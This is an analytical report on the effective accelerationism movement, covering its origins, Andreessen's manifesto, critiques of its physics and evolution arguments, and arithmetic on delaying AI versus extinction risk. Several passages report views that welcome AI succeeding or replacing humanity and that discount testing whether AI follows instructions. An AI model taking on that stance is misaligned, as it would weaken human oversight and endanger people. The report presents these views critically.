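# Effective accelerationism and AI founders who reject safety constraints

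## What effective accelerationism is and where it came from

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc and pronounced "ee-ack", is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its followers want people to build artificial intelligence, and new technology generally, as fast as they can, and believe that attempts to restrain AI do more harm than good. The movement is loose and has never had much of a programme. For most of its existence it has consisted of pseudonymous accounts, group chats, late-night audio discussions and a tag, "e/acc", that sympathisers add to their profile names. Some sympathisers, though, run technology companies or decide which ones get funding.

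### A joke among engineers

The founders of effective accelerationism met early in the Covid pandemic on Twitter Spaces, the site's voice-chat feature. Many of them worked for large technology companies. Nadia Asparouhova's early 2024 article in The New Atlantis, *Tech Strikes Back*, describes them as frustrated with their employers' tame ambitions and wary of complaining under their own names. The central figure posted as Beff Jezos, a spoonerism of Jeff Bezos. He announced "effective accelerationism" in May 2022 in a tweet that he later admitted was a bit of a "shitpost". That same month, he and three other pseudonymous accounts, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle, set out the idea in a newsletter. Reactions ranged from puzzlement to scorn. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who often criticises the industry, called the group "absolutely bonkers".

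On 10 July 2022, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published a longer statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, as a list of claims. They argue from thermodynamics that a "will of the universe" favours larger and smarter civilisations, and they describe capitalism as a form of intelligence that regulators can only hamper. They also refer readers to an earlier "original post by Swarthy", so the usual story of four founders and one newsletter is probably slightly oversimplified.

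In *The Automation Race*, a report from December 2023, the journalist Kevin Roose quotes the man behind Beff Jezos on friends who worked on powerful technologies and got depressed "because the whole system tells them that they are bad". He had wanted "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes". By his account, e/acc began as a remedy for low morale. That leaves open how much it has to do with running a company, since a belief about how engineers should feel doesn't necessarily affect how long a company tests a model.

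### The quarrel with effective altruism

The name is a play on effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. One of its roots, as Molly White notes in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, is a 1971 essay by the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued that a person owes as much to a child on the other side of the world as to the child next door. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, and William MacAskill, then a student, founded what is now the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2009, according to New Humanist's *A dangerous calculation*. The movement's characteristic tool is expected value. Its members multiply the value of an outcome by its probability and compare the result with what the same money would do elsewhere.

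For years that calculation favored malaria nets and tablets, which save lives cheaply. It can also favor spending on AI risk. If advanced AI might kill everyone and prevent all future generations, even a small probability of that makes the expected loss enormous, and paying researchers to reduce the probability can look like a better use of money than nets. Such a danger is called an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

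e/acc rejects the charity and the caution alike. Beff Jezos called giving to charity "a waste", because a charity does not grow and sustain itself as a corporation does, and told his readers to put money into startups instead, a remark that Mother Jones recorded. As for AI, the *Notes* of 2022 already complain of "anti-AGI factions" within effective altruism, AGI being artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at most intellectual work. The movement's mocking names for its opponents are "doomers", for people who fear an AI catastrophe, and "decels", for people who want to slow down.

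The founders do not necessarily oppose all work on making AI safe. Bayeslord objected to that reading, writing that "reliability engineering is valuable work" and that he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". Asparouhova takes this at face value. A company could hold e/acc views and still test its models with care, though whether any does is a factual question.

### The older accelerationism of Nick Land

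The other half of the name, "accelerationism," has a longer history. Roger Zelazny's novel *Lord of Light* (1967) features revolutionaries called Accelerationists, who want to lift their society to a higher level through technology. In 2010 the critical theorist Benjamin Noys applied the word to certain French thinkers of the 1970s, including Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who in his reading wanted to push capitalism and technology to their extremes. Homeland Security News Wire's *Accelerationism and the ‘Post-Labor’ Dystopia* traces this history. Left-wing writers later hoped to use automation for egalitarian ends. The accelerationism described in reporting on extremism is a racist, apocalyptic current distinct from e/acc.

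The e/acc founders drew on Nick Land, a British philosopher who developed his version of accelerationism in the 1990s. Land treats capitalism as a force with its own direction that, together with AI, ends in a "techno-capital singularity", the point at which technology escapes human control. The philosopher Vincent Lê set out Land's position in a June 2026 essay. *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (Science and Culture Today, 2026) summarises that position as the view that capitalism is uniquely suited to bring about "the human species' extinction" in favour of an artificial superintelligence. Lê adds that these ideas "radically diverge from the reigning conceptions of accelerationism today".

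Effective accelerationists differ in how far they depart from Land. The *Notes* credit him with the view of capitalism as intelligence and profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". In them, Beff Jezos calls himself a post-humanist and expects intelligence to leave the human body behind to reach the stars. That puts him close to Land, who also embraces a future that human values no longer govern. The investor Marc Andreessen, who became the movement's best-known supporter, borrowed Land's "techno-capital machine" but insisted that it "works for us". The e/acc label can therefore cover both people who welcome the replacement of humanity and people who expect cheaper goods and fifty billion humans. Critics tend to focus on the first group. Peter S. Park, an AI researcher at MIT who directs an AI safety advocacy group, told Roose that e/acc was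 "a dangerous unaccountable ideology inspired by replacing humanity with AI".

### How the label spread in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work for at least six months on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than a thousand people signed at the outset, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. In May leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement on the "risk of extinction from AI". People who built the technology were now asking governments to worry about it. Asparouhova argues that e/acc appealed to many technologists, including many who did not work on AI, as a response to that loss of nerve.

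Andreessen added "e/acc" to his profile. *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Garry Tan, president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, did the same. Asparouhova also lists Chris Prucha of the software company Notion, Ciaran Lee of Intercom and Jim O'Neill, a science investor and former US official, as interested. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, jokingly told Beff Jezos "you cannot out-accelerate me", which is weak evidence that he is a follower. In an informal Twitter poll, e/acc followers split about evenly between left and right.

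A tag in a profile is weak evidence of anything, because adding one takes no effort and commits the person to nothing. But a young engineer could tell from it which side a prominent investor was on.

### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen, who co-founded the early web-browser company Netscape and then the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), went much further than a tag. On 16 October 2023 he posted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on the firm's website. The manifesto (Andreessen, 2023) has about 5,200 words under fifteen headings and reads more like a confession of faith than an essay. Most paragraphs are a sentence or two long, and well over a hundred sentences assert what "we believe". Instead of notes, it has a list of 56 "patron saints", from Adam Smith to the fictional character John Galt. One passage adapts the Italian Futurist manifesto of 1909, replacing poetry with technology.

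He argues for his claims only briefly, and not for all of them. He says that growth is the source of everything good, that technology is the only lasting source of growth, that free markets produce technology best, and that AI is a "universal problem solver". From this he concludes, among other things, that slowing AI down is a form of murder.

Andreessen then names the enemies, which he calls "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He describes a six-decade "demoralization campaign" that has gone by twelve names, starting with "existential risk" and including "sustainability", "social responsibility", "stakeholder capitalism", the "Precautionary Principle", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management". A longer list of enemies follows, including stagnation, central planning, bureaucracy, cartels, credentialed experts and deceleration. Several of the twelve names are just slogans,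 but "trust and safety" and "risk management" are also departments in ordinary companies, with staff and budgets. Andreessen does not ask any company to close them, but a founder who took him literally would at least question their purpose.

He never uses the words "effective accelerationism" in the text, but readers have reasonably taken it as an e/acc document. He declares that "we believe in accelerationism", which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He takes his central image from Land and names him as a patron saint, along with @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord. Those two come first only because the list is alphabetical and the @ sign sorts before letters.

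Its author is also an investor, and Mother Jones pointed out that a16z has put money into dozens of AI companies. Those investments would benefit from a lack of constraints on AI, so it is hard to tell from the text alone whether he is writing from conviction or financial interest, and it may well be both. Beneath the manifesto, the firm prints a notice that posts express the views of individual staff and not of a16z. Every investment firm carries a similar notice, but it is a fair reason not to treat a partner's beliefs as a record of what his firm does.

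Andreessen denies being political ("a material philosophy, not a political philosophy") or utopian. The day after Andreessen published his manifesto, Meyer (2023) rejected both denials in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Meyer seems plainly right about the politics, since Andreessen takes a side by listing statism, collectivism and central planning among his enemies.

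### A party and an unmasking

Three weeks later, on a Monday night in November 2023, e/acc held its coming-out party at a three-storey nightclub in San Francisco, a few hours after OpenAI had hosted an event for developers nearby. Hundreds of people filled the club, where a banner read "Accelerate or Die". Roose describes a mostly young, mostly male crowd and a sign with the motto "Come and Take It" on a diagram of a neural network. The musician Grimes, who played at the party, had warned the founders on a Twitter Space that March that they were "freaking people out" and would provoke the regulation they feared.

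The party was called "Keep AI Open", a reference to the movement's one fairly definite demand about AI, that large corporations should not control it. In practice this usually means releasing a model's trained parameters, known as open weights, so that anyone can run and alter the model.

Later that month, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and took him back within a week. Some people saw the episode as a fight between effective altruists and accelerationists, an interpretation Émile Torres sets out in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. Whether or not it was accurate, this interpretation linked a fringe movement to a major business story.

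On 1 December *Forbes* identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a French-Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and now ran Extropic, an AI hardware startup. Verdon had not wanted to be identified, but he soon began to speak under his own name. Later that month, the interviewer in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* presented Beff Jezos as the creator of e/acc, and Verdon told him that billionaires had earned their power by allocating capital well. The disclosure also complicated the movement's image by showing that its loudest opponent of limits on AI hoped to sell AI chips.

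### Whether the movement is over

Verdon carried on, and in December 2024 he discussed a "Second Amendment for AI" in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). By then Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz had backed Donald Trump's successful campaign. After the election, Mark Pincus, founder of the games company Zynga, invoked effective accelerationism by name.

Discussion of e/acc then declined. In April 2026 an essayist called the movement "for the most part, dead" because hardly anyone on Twitter or technology podcasts mentioned it any more. He argued that AI had become ordinary, so believing in it no longer set anyone apart. A reader replied that e/acc's supporters had only ever wanted a technology industry free of regulation and had little left to do once they got it.

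The essayist offers an impression without counting accounts or mentions, and several signs suggest that e/acc is still active. On 9 April 2026 a16z posted *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, a debate between Verdon and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Buterin defended what he calls d/acc, a proposal to speed up defensive and decentralising technologies first. The programme notes from a16z crypto present the two positions as rival visions of AI's future. Verdon also gave a long interview for a documentary film, and the physicist Steve Hsu released the interview on Manifold as *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*. In October 2026 *Acceleraționismul, noua religie a modernității*, a column in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, still ranked e/acc among the most influential ideologies of the age.

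I would not, as it were, bet much on any of these.

A debate on a16z's own channel shows that the firm is still interested. Its only other contribution this year was to repost, on 1 January, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), an episode recorded to discuss the manifesto. The reports of Tan's support date from 2023 and early 2024. As a group of people who meet online and recruit one another, e/acc may well have faded.

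Some political events support the reader's theory that e/acc has won. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* reports that the US Department of Defense posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism" in 2026, and that a struggle over AI safety policy followed between effective altruists and the Trump White House. The government's opposition to e/acc's oldest opponent is a success of sorts for e/acc, although nothing here shows that e/acc caused it. But the struggle is still going on, which weakens the case that the movement has won. Public opinion is stronger evidence against the theory. In *Wie KI-Bremser und Beschleuniger sich bekämpfen*, Jannis Brühl wrote in September 2026 that the fear of AI as a threat to humanity's existence had become mainstream, and quoted Senator Bernie Sanders, who rates the potential danger above that of nuclear weapons. The founders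 had set out to stop that fear from spreading. The theory is also hard to test, because a movement may go quiet after either winning or losing.

The e/acc label has probably declined more than the demand behind it, so a search for people who still use the label would miss many who share the view. In this report, a declared accelerationist is a founder or investor who has publicly adopted the label or published e/acc's main claims as their own. Andreessen has done both. A caution-rejecting founder is one who says publicly that AI safety constraints do more harm than good, whether or not they use the label.

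### From belief to conduct

The actions of such people matter most at the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Those companies publish documents, such as safety frameworks and system cards, that let readers compare what a founder professes with what the company did. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card is published with a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards.

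The question is whether the belief changes that conduct, and how. A founder who thinks caution does harm might hire different people and lose others, cut testing before a release, or continue a training run when a rival would pause it. An investor with the same view might fund companies that share it and pay for election campaigns against regulation. Or the belief might change very little, because a company competing for revenue already has enough reason to hurry, whatever its founder thinks of effective altruists.

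## The argument from physics and evolution

The founders of effective accelerationism first argued for it from physics. In the *Notes* of July 2022, Beff Jezos and bayeslord start with the thermodynamics of living matter and only get to the regulation of technology some twenty points later. The points overlap and the order wanders, but the argument comes down to five claims:

1. Matter with a supply of energy from outside tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more of that energy and dissipates it, which means turning it into waste heat. Futures in which matter does this well are exponentially more probable.
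2. Life is a case of this, because organisms that copy themselves burn through energy faster. Evolution and intelligence are further cases.
3. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Capitalism moves resources to the useful ones, so it is a form of intelligence too.
4. People should help this process along.
5. Regulators who restrict a new technology reduce the variety that the process feeds on, so they should not slow AI.

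The first three claims describe the world, the fourth is about what people should do in response, and the fifth applies the fourth to AI. Beff Jezos and bayeslord offer the least argument for the fourth. The physics still deserves serious attention because they present it as the foundation for the rest.

### England's inequality

The first claim comes from Jeremy England, a physicist who did the work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, England (2012) asked how much heat a bacterium must give off to become two bacteria.

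He began with a rule about reversibility. When the atoms of a system in contact with surroundings at a steady temperature go from one arrangement to another, the probability of that change divided by the probability of the reverse change equals e^(Q/kT). Q is the heat the system releases, T is the temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The more heat a process releases, the less likely it is to be reversed. For example, billiard balls warm the cloth slightly as they roll to a stop, and in practice that heat never sets them rolling again.

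England then sorted the possible arrangements into those a microbiologist would count as one bacterium and those she would count as two, and averaged over each group. The journal version of the paper, England's *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013), contains the result that people usually quote:

Δs_tot ≥ ln(g/δ)

Δs_tot is the total entropy that one act of copying produces, expressed as a pure number. It equals the change in entropy inside the system plus the heat released divided by the temperature. The rate at which each replicator makes copies is g, the rate at which each one falls back into exactly the ingredients it came from is δ, and ln is the natural logarithm. A replicator that multiplies quickly and rarely falls apart has a large g/δ, so copying it must produce more entropy.

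England applied the idea to a small RNA molecule that copies itself. It doubles in about an hour and has a half-life of about four years, so copying it must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole. Measurements suggest that the reaction releases about 10. DNA is far more durable, which raises the minimum to 16, more than the reaction releases. A DNA molecule therefore could not copy itself that fast through the same reaction.

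This result only sets a minimum for the heat a replicator gives off. It doesn't imply that more wasteful replicators are more probable. A bacterium that gave off ten times as much heat, with the same growth rate and durability, would also satisfy the inequality. England calculated that *E. coli* gives off less than three times the minimum heat, and he thought it remarkable that a cell could be so efficient.

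The lower bound may not hold. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, uses the same branch of physics as England but disputes the usual interpretation of δ. If replicators both multiplied and turned back into their ingredients at fixed rates per replicator, the entropy produced in making each copy would have to exceed a number that grows without limit as the population grows, and no real replicator can meet that condition.

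Real replicators mostly decay into something other than the ingredients they grew from. *E. coli* bacteria, for example, die at a rate of about 5 in 10,000 per generation, but they don't turn back into sugar and oxygen. Kolchinsky put that death rate into the inequality and got a minimum of 7.6 for the entropy that a division produces, while England estimated the actual amount at 330 billion. The inequality holds in that case, but the minimum is too low to rule out anything a biologist would care about.

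### What "dissipative adaptation" can predict

The founders of e/acc could correctly answer that they rely on a different result. The *Notes* use the phrase "dissipative adaptation", and *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), which England co-wrote, gives the mathematics for it. He and his colleagues drop the assumption of self-replication. They take a system driven from outside, such as molecules in sunlight, and compare the chances of its ending up in one state or another.

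*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, examines the equation with e/acc in mind. It accepts the derivation but points out that dissipation is only one of several factors that determine the outcome. The others include the internal energy of each state and how easily the system could return from each state to where it began. If these other factors are equal, the system is more likely to end up in the state that it reaches by dissipating more. They are hardly ever equal, and nobody can calculate them for anything as complicated as a planet.

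Mercury has no life, but it takes in and dissipates roughly as much solar energy as Earth because, although smaller, it is much closer to the Sun. A patch of bare soil also turns sunlight into heat about as well as a tree does.

The *Notes* apply the idea to the whole universe, where it fails because the mathematics requires an outside source of energy, and physicists know of none outside the universe. The essayist adds that if the goal were to produce entropy, black holes would produce far more of it than life does. Dropping a bacterium's food into a black hole makes more entropy than letting the bacterium and all its descendants eat it.

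England has been more careful than his admirers, at least sometimes. A reader of the LessWrong essay quotes a 2015 paper in which England warns that dissipation does not have to keep rising, and that the most likely outcome is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet". He was bolder with journalists, saying in 2014 that life "should be as unsurprising as rocks rolling downhill".

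Quanta Magazine's *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life* (2017) reported some evidence for England's theory from simulations. He and Jordan Horowitz simulated a soup of 25 chemicals in which an outside energy source boosted some reactions. Many runs settled into ordinary equilibrium, but the soup reached rare states of extreme energy use four times as often as chance would predict. England told the magazine he was not claiming to know where life came from. Eugene Shakhnovich, a Harvard chemist who had supervised him as an undergraduate, called any link to biology "pure and shameless speculations".

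That criticism seems too harsh on the simulation but about right for what e/acc builds on it. The *Notes* treat life and intelligence as cases of a single tendency, but the tendency can operate without either. Sara Walker, who studies the origins of life, pointed out to Quanta Magazine that Jupiter's Great Red Spot has been dissipating energy for at least 300 years. The storm does not process information as even a bacterium does. England himself allows in Science Focus' *The origin of life* that something could harvest energy very well but be unable to copy itself.

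The step to companies and states is even weaker. England's equations describe particles in contact with a heat bath, and Beff Jezos and bayeslord offer no calculation that extends them to corporations. They also don't address a remark in England's first paper that raises a problem for their argument. Self-replication, he wrote, happens "relative to an observer", because someone must first decide what counts as a copy. The same rearrangement of atoms can be described as one more bacterium or as slightly less sugar. In the *Notes*, Jezos and bayeslord choose to count civilisations, but someone else could choose to count another kind of thing in the same history, such as cockroaches.

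### Fisher's theorem, with solvent

The second borrowed idea comes from biology. In 1930 the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. In its modern form, the rise in mean fitness that selection causes in one generation equals the additive genetic variance in fitness divided by the mean fitness. Fitness here means only the average number of offspring. Additive genetic variance is the part of the variation in fitness that comes from the sum of genes' separate effects, which parents pass on reliably. The theorem covers only the direct effect of selection, so mean fitness can still fall if the climate worsens or a competitor arrives.

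Beff Jezos and bayeslord cite the theorem for their fifth claim. They leave out the words "additive genetic" and conclude that a society must protect variance to stay adaptable. The arithmetic supports part of this conclusion.

In this example, half of 100 workshops clean their tools with a cheap solvent that damages their workers' lungs, and the other half use a safe one that costs more. Each workshop opens branches or closes according to its profits, and each branch copies its parent's methods exactly, so all the variation is heritable. A workshop's fitness is the average number of workshops it turns into by the next year. The choice of solvent makes little difference to profits in the first row of the table and a large difference in the second.

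| Fitness of safe and harmful workshops | Variance at the start | Mean fitness, start and after one year | Harmful share after one year | Harmful share after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.01 | 1.00, then 1.01 | 55% | 60% |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.00, then 1.25 | 75% | 90% |

Both rows are consistent with the theorem. Mean fitness starts at 1, so it rises in the first year by exactly the variance. With 25 times the variance, selection works 25 times as fast. After two years in the second row, mean fitness is up by 40 per cent, so a biologist would say the population is adapting very well, even though nine workshops in ten are making their workers ill.

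The *Notes* are right that variance speeds selection, but they give no reason to think that selection leads to good outcomes. That depends on what makes a workshop grow. A heavy enough fine on the harmful solvent would reverse the result, and the safe workshops would take over at the same rate. Such a fine changes which workshops are fit, as many regulations are meant to do, and it need not reduce variance.

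In the second row, the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09 in two years because the losers disappear. Selection reduces the variety it depends on, so the instructions "let competition run" and "preserve variance" will sometimes conflict. The *Notes* also use variance to argue for markets over central control, which is a separate argument with better evidence.

### From "favoured" to "good"

Even if the physics were right and the universe did favour larger and cleverer civilisations, it would not follow that anybody should help. David Hume complained in 1740 that moral writers move from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining how, and philosophers now call this the is-ought problem. A reader who commented under the *Notes* illustrated it with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should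 feed younger organisms. He explains the nitrogen cycle to her instead, and although his facts may all be right, they do not justify refusing to treat her.

An accelerationist can repair the argument by adding a value judgment. Guillaume Verdon, the man behind the Beff Jezos persona, more or less did so on the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023. He called consciousness precious and said that people who cherish it have a responsibility to scale it up, because the options are "to grow or die". Adding the premise that more conscious life is better makes the step from "is" to "ought" valid, but that premise is Verdon's own and does not follow from thermodynamics.

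Many of his opponents also share this premise. People who fear that a badly made AI will kill everybody usually fear it because they think conscious life is precious. The remaining disagreement is about how dangerous the technology is, and England's equations are irrelevant to that question.

If growth is inevitable, it will happen without a movement on Twitter to promote it. If the movement is necessary, growth is not inevitable, and people can ask whether they want it. The LessWrong essay compares the situation to that of a person thrown out of an aeroplane, who cannot choose whether to obey gravity.

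Verdon told Fridman in the interview that arrangements of matter which acquire and dissipate more energy are "exponentially more likely". This is a subtler position than the slogan about the will of the universe, because it describes a statistical tendency that people can still fail to follow. He thinks pessimism makes failure more likely because people who expect decline bring it about, and he started a movement partly to spread optimism.

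Verdon's conclusion from this is closer to practical advice than to a moral duty. He says people can align themselves with growth, or they can get left behind, give up technology and "move back in the forest". Advice to join the winning side can be sound, since a firm may have good reason to adopt a machine it dislikes if all its rivals are buying one. But Verdon's two options leave out cases in between, such as a laboratory that keeps developing a model but spends another three months testing it. When Fridman asked about a middle ground, Verdon answered that the market would supply the caution.

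Fridman also asked Verdon for the probability that AI kills most or all humans, and Verdon declined to give one. He said that the world is too chaotic for such estimates, that evolution has biased people towards imagining frightening futures, and that the only thing to go on is the laws of physics, which favour growth. This is the weakest of his replies. His objection about chaos applies equally to forecasts of a "better and grander" future. Physics does not solve that problem, because an equation that cannot distinguish Earth from Mercury is not much use for predicting what AI will do to people.

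### The claim about "zombies"

The *Notes* answer one version of the fear. An AI might be very capable but have no inner experience, and if such systems took over, the universe would be full of activity with nobody there to enjoy it. Beff Jezos and bayeslord say there is "no need to worry" about such "zombie" intelligences, because they would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage against conscious ones.

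They give no evidence for this and describe no mechanism. England's mathematics includes growth rate, durability and heat, but not experience. The best argument for their claim is that evolution produced conscious animals, so consciousness may have been the easiest way for an animal to get certain abilities. Even if that is true of brains, it may not be true of software, which engineers build by other methods and keep if it is useful. The *Notes* also suppose that intelligence above some level brings consciousness with it, which may be true, but nobody knows.

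The founders say they want to carry "the light of consciousness" to the stars. If unconscious systems can outcompete conscious ones, the process the founders want to speed up could end consciousness. By their own standard, they would then have done something terrible.

### AI as humanity's successor

The *Notes* express no allegiance to biological life and leave open what happens to human beings. Beff Jezos and bayeslord compare people who insist on the human form to astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of everything. They also argue that if every ancestral species had feared "evolutionary forks from itself", humans would never have existed. That is true, but the ancestral species are extinct, and it is hard to see how they benefited, though their descendants may be glad of the outcome. A fork can also leave both branches alive, but people worry that humans would not survive this one.

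Fridman quoted Dan Hendrycks to Verdon. Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, agrees that AI development is an evolutionary process and concludes that natural selection will favour AIs over humans, possibly to the point of human extinction. Verdon replied that selection happens through the market, where people run the AI systems they find useful and those systems spread, much as people once turned wolves into dogs. He expects humans to augment themselves with AI and thinks the combination will be powerful. He said "it's not clear to me" that pure AI would displace it.

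This is a reasonable account of the present. Dogs turned out friendly because people controlled which ones bred, and at the moment people decide which models to pay for. The reply gets weaker as AI systems take over more of the buying and deciding. It is also hard to reconcile with Verdon's claim a few minutes earlier that the world will converge on whatever configuration "leads to maximal growth". That principle favours people if people and AI grow fastest together, but if AI alone grows faster, it favours AI alone and leaves him no grounds for objecting.

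Other prominent people in the field have reached similar conclusions without relying on England's work. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, argued that AI will inevitably succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it. He has since defended the prediction by arguing that no authority speaks for all humans and that the most intelligent agents tend to gain power over time. He counts augmented humans among the possible successors, which brings his view close to Verdon's. His forecast might be right, but to justify welcoming succession he needs the same missing premise about value.

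The view of Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, is harder to establish because it is known mainly through other people's accounts. The physicist Max Tegmark wrote in his book *Life 3.0* (2017) that he heard Page argue about it with Elon Musk at a party. By Tegmark's account, Page thought digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and he accused Musk of being "speciesist" for treating silicon-based life as inferior. Page's moral claim is that what a mind is made of should not decide how much it matters. Someone can fully accept this and still object to replacing humans, because putting human minds at risk fails to treat them as the equals of digital ones.

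Many accelerationists reject these ideas. Marc Andreessen's techno-capital machine is meant to work for people, and his manifesto promises a much larger human population. The *Notes* attribute post-humanism only to "parts of e/acc", with Beff as the example. Others hold a position in between. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) agrees that people should align with the will of the universe and will eventually have to leave biology behind, but says humans should first expand into the solar system, in this century. It also suggests that explaining life will probably take new physics. It welcomes Verdon's description of e/acc as a framework that anyone can "fork", as programmers do when they copy a project and develop it in their own direction.

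So a founder who identifies with effective accelerationism may or may not object to AI replacing humans. Inside a company, that could matter more than the argument from thermodynamics. A founder who shares Andreessen's view still needs AI to follow instructions, so he has a reason to pay for tests of whether it will. A founder who sincerely regards AI as a worthy successor to humanity has less reason to pay for them, because he might approve of the outcome they are meant to prevent.

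## The argument that delay costs lives

Many accelerationists argue for speed on humane grounds and have no wish for a successor species. They say AI will save lives, so anyone who slows it down lets people die. Marc Andreessen took this argument furthest in his 2023 manifesto. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen manifesto says AI regulation is a form of murder* quotes him calling AI "our Philosopher's Stone" and warning that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He considers it "a form of murder" to stop an AI from existing if people then die whom it could have saved.

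The line is easy to mock, but there is a serious argument behind it, with three premises:

- AI will prevent many deaths that would otherwise happen.
- Restraints on AI postpone this.
- Postponing a rescue is morally like killing.

Whether AI will save lives and whether restraint delays it are questions of fact. The comparison with killing is a moral claim that medical progress could not prove.

### Murder or a late rescue

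Murder normally requires an intention to kill, and a legislator who votes for safety tests has no such intention. The best accelerationist answer is to drop the word "murder" but still argue that causing delay is wrong. Someone who holds back a lifeguard does something worse than a bystander who doesn't help, and a government that bans a useful technology is more like the person holding back the lifeguard. This comparison seems right, but it assumes that the lifeguard would have reached the swimmer without drowning anyone else. The dispute about AI is largely about whether it can save lives without killing other people.

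While drug regulators check a good drug, some patients die waiting for it, but the same checks save lives when a drug is dangerous. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has founded two AI companies, complained that Andreessen never mentions thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Andreessen doesn't mention Chernobyl or the threat of nuclear war either. Marcus also points to airworthiness rules, which keep aeroplanes "unbelievably safe". These rules slow down aircraft makers but save lives, so slowing a technology down doesn't always cause deaths. An accelerationist could reply that caution about nuclear reactors left people breathing coal smoke. Both examples are fair, and together they suggest that whether delay saves lives depends on the technology and the rule.

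Pixel Envy's *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* points out that Andreessen uses the word "murder" for deaths caused by too much caution but not for deaths caused by too little. By the same reasoning, those deaths should count as murder too. Applying the principle to both means counting the deaths on each side, so it no longer favours speed.

Fortune (2023) made a simpler objection by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and hardly anyone was. The open letter of March 2023 asked for a pause only on the most powerful general models, not on programs such as those that read X-rays. But the general models might speed up medical research the most, in which case pausing them would also delay some cures.

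### The break-even sum

About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8.2 billion. Suppose, very generously to Andreessen, that AI would prevent every one of those deaths and that a one-year delay forgoes them all. The delay then costs 60 million lives. If it also cuts the chance that AI kills everybody by some amount *p*, it saves *p* × 8.2 billion lives on average. The two are equal when

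*p* = 60 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.73 per cent.

A year's delay can be expected to save more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of universal death by more than 0.73 percentage points, for example from 5 per cent to 4.2 per cent. The result depends a good deal on which gains and losses one counts.

| What counts | Lost through a year's delay | Lost if everyone dies | Break-even cut in risk (percentage points) |
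|---|---|---|---|
| AI prevents all deaths | 60 million lives | 8.2 billion lives | 0.73 |
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 6 million lives | 8.2 billion lives | 0.07 |
| Life-years, with ordinary lifespans | 1.2 billion years | 328 billion years | 0.37 |
| All deaths, plus 100 billion future people | 60 million lives | 108.2 billion lives | 0.06 |

The life-years row is based on the assumption that a person saved from death would live another 20 years on average, while the average person alive has 40 left. The gap exists because most people who die are old. If AI also abolished ageing, the gap would close and the answer would return to about 0.73, since a saved 80-year-old and a child could both expect to live for centuries.

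The manifesto's own examples are more modest. According to TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto*, Andreessen lists car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could fix. Road accidents kill roughly 1.2 million people a year. If AI prevented only those deaths, a year's delay would need to cut the risk of human extinction by about one in 7,000 to save as many lives, on average, as it lost.

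Counting future people changes the calculation most, and 100 billion is a cautious estimate of their number. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point was worth at least 100 million lives, a claim that Olle Häggström quotes with some alarm in *Full speed ahead!*. Fewer people than that die in a year, so on these figures almost any reduction in risk, even one far too small to measure, would justify a year's delay. That result is a reason to be careful with this kind of calculation as well as with AI.

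An accelerationist can accept all this arithmetic and still reject delay. In the first row of the table, a one-year pause is justified only if it reduces the risk of extinction by at least 0.73 percentage points. Someone who puts the total risk of extinction from AI at 0.5 per cent could therefore never justify the pause on that basis.

### Wealth and lifespan

The Stanford economist Charles Jones studied a related choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his model, a planner decides how many years to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the best stopping time is highly sensitive to the curvature of utility, which is how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

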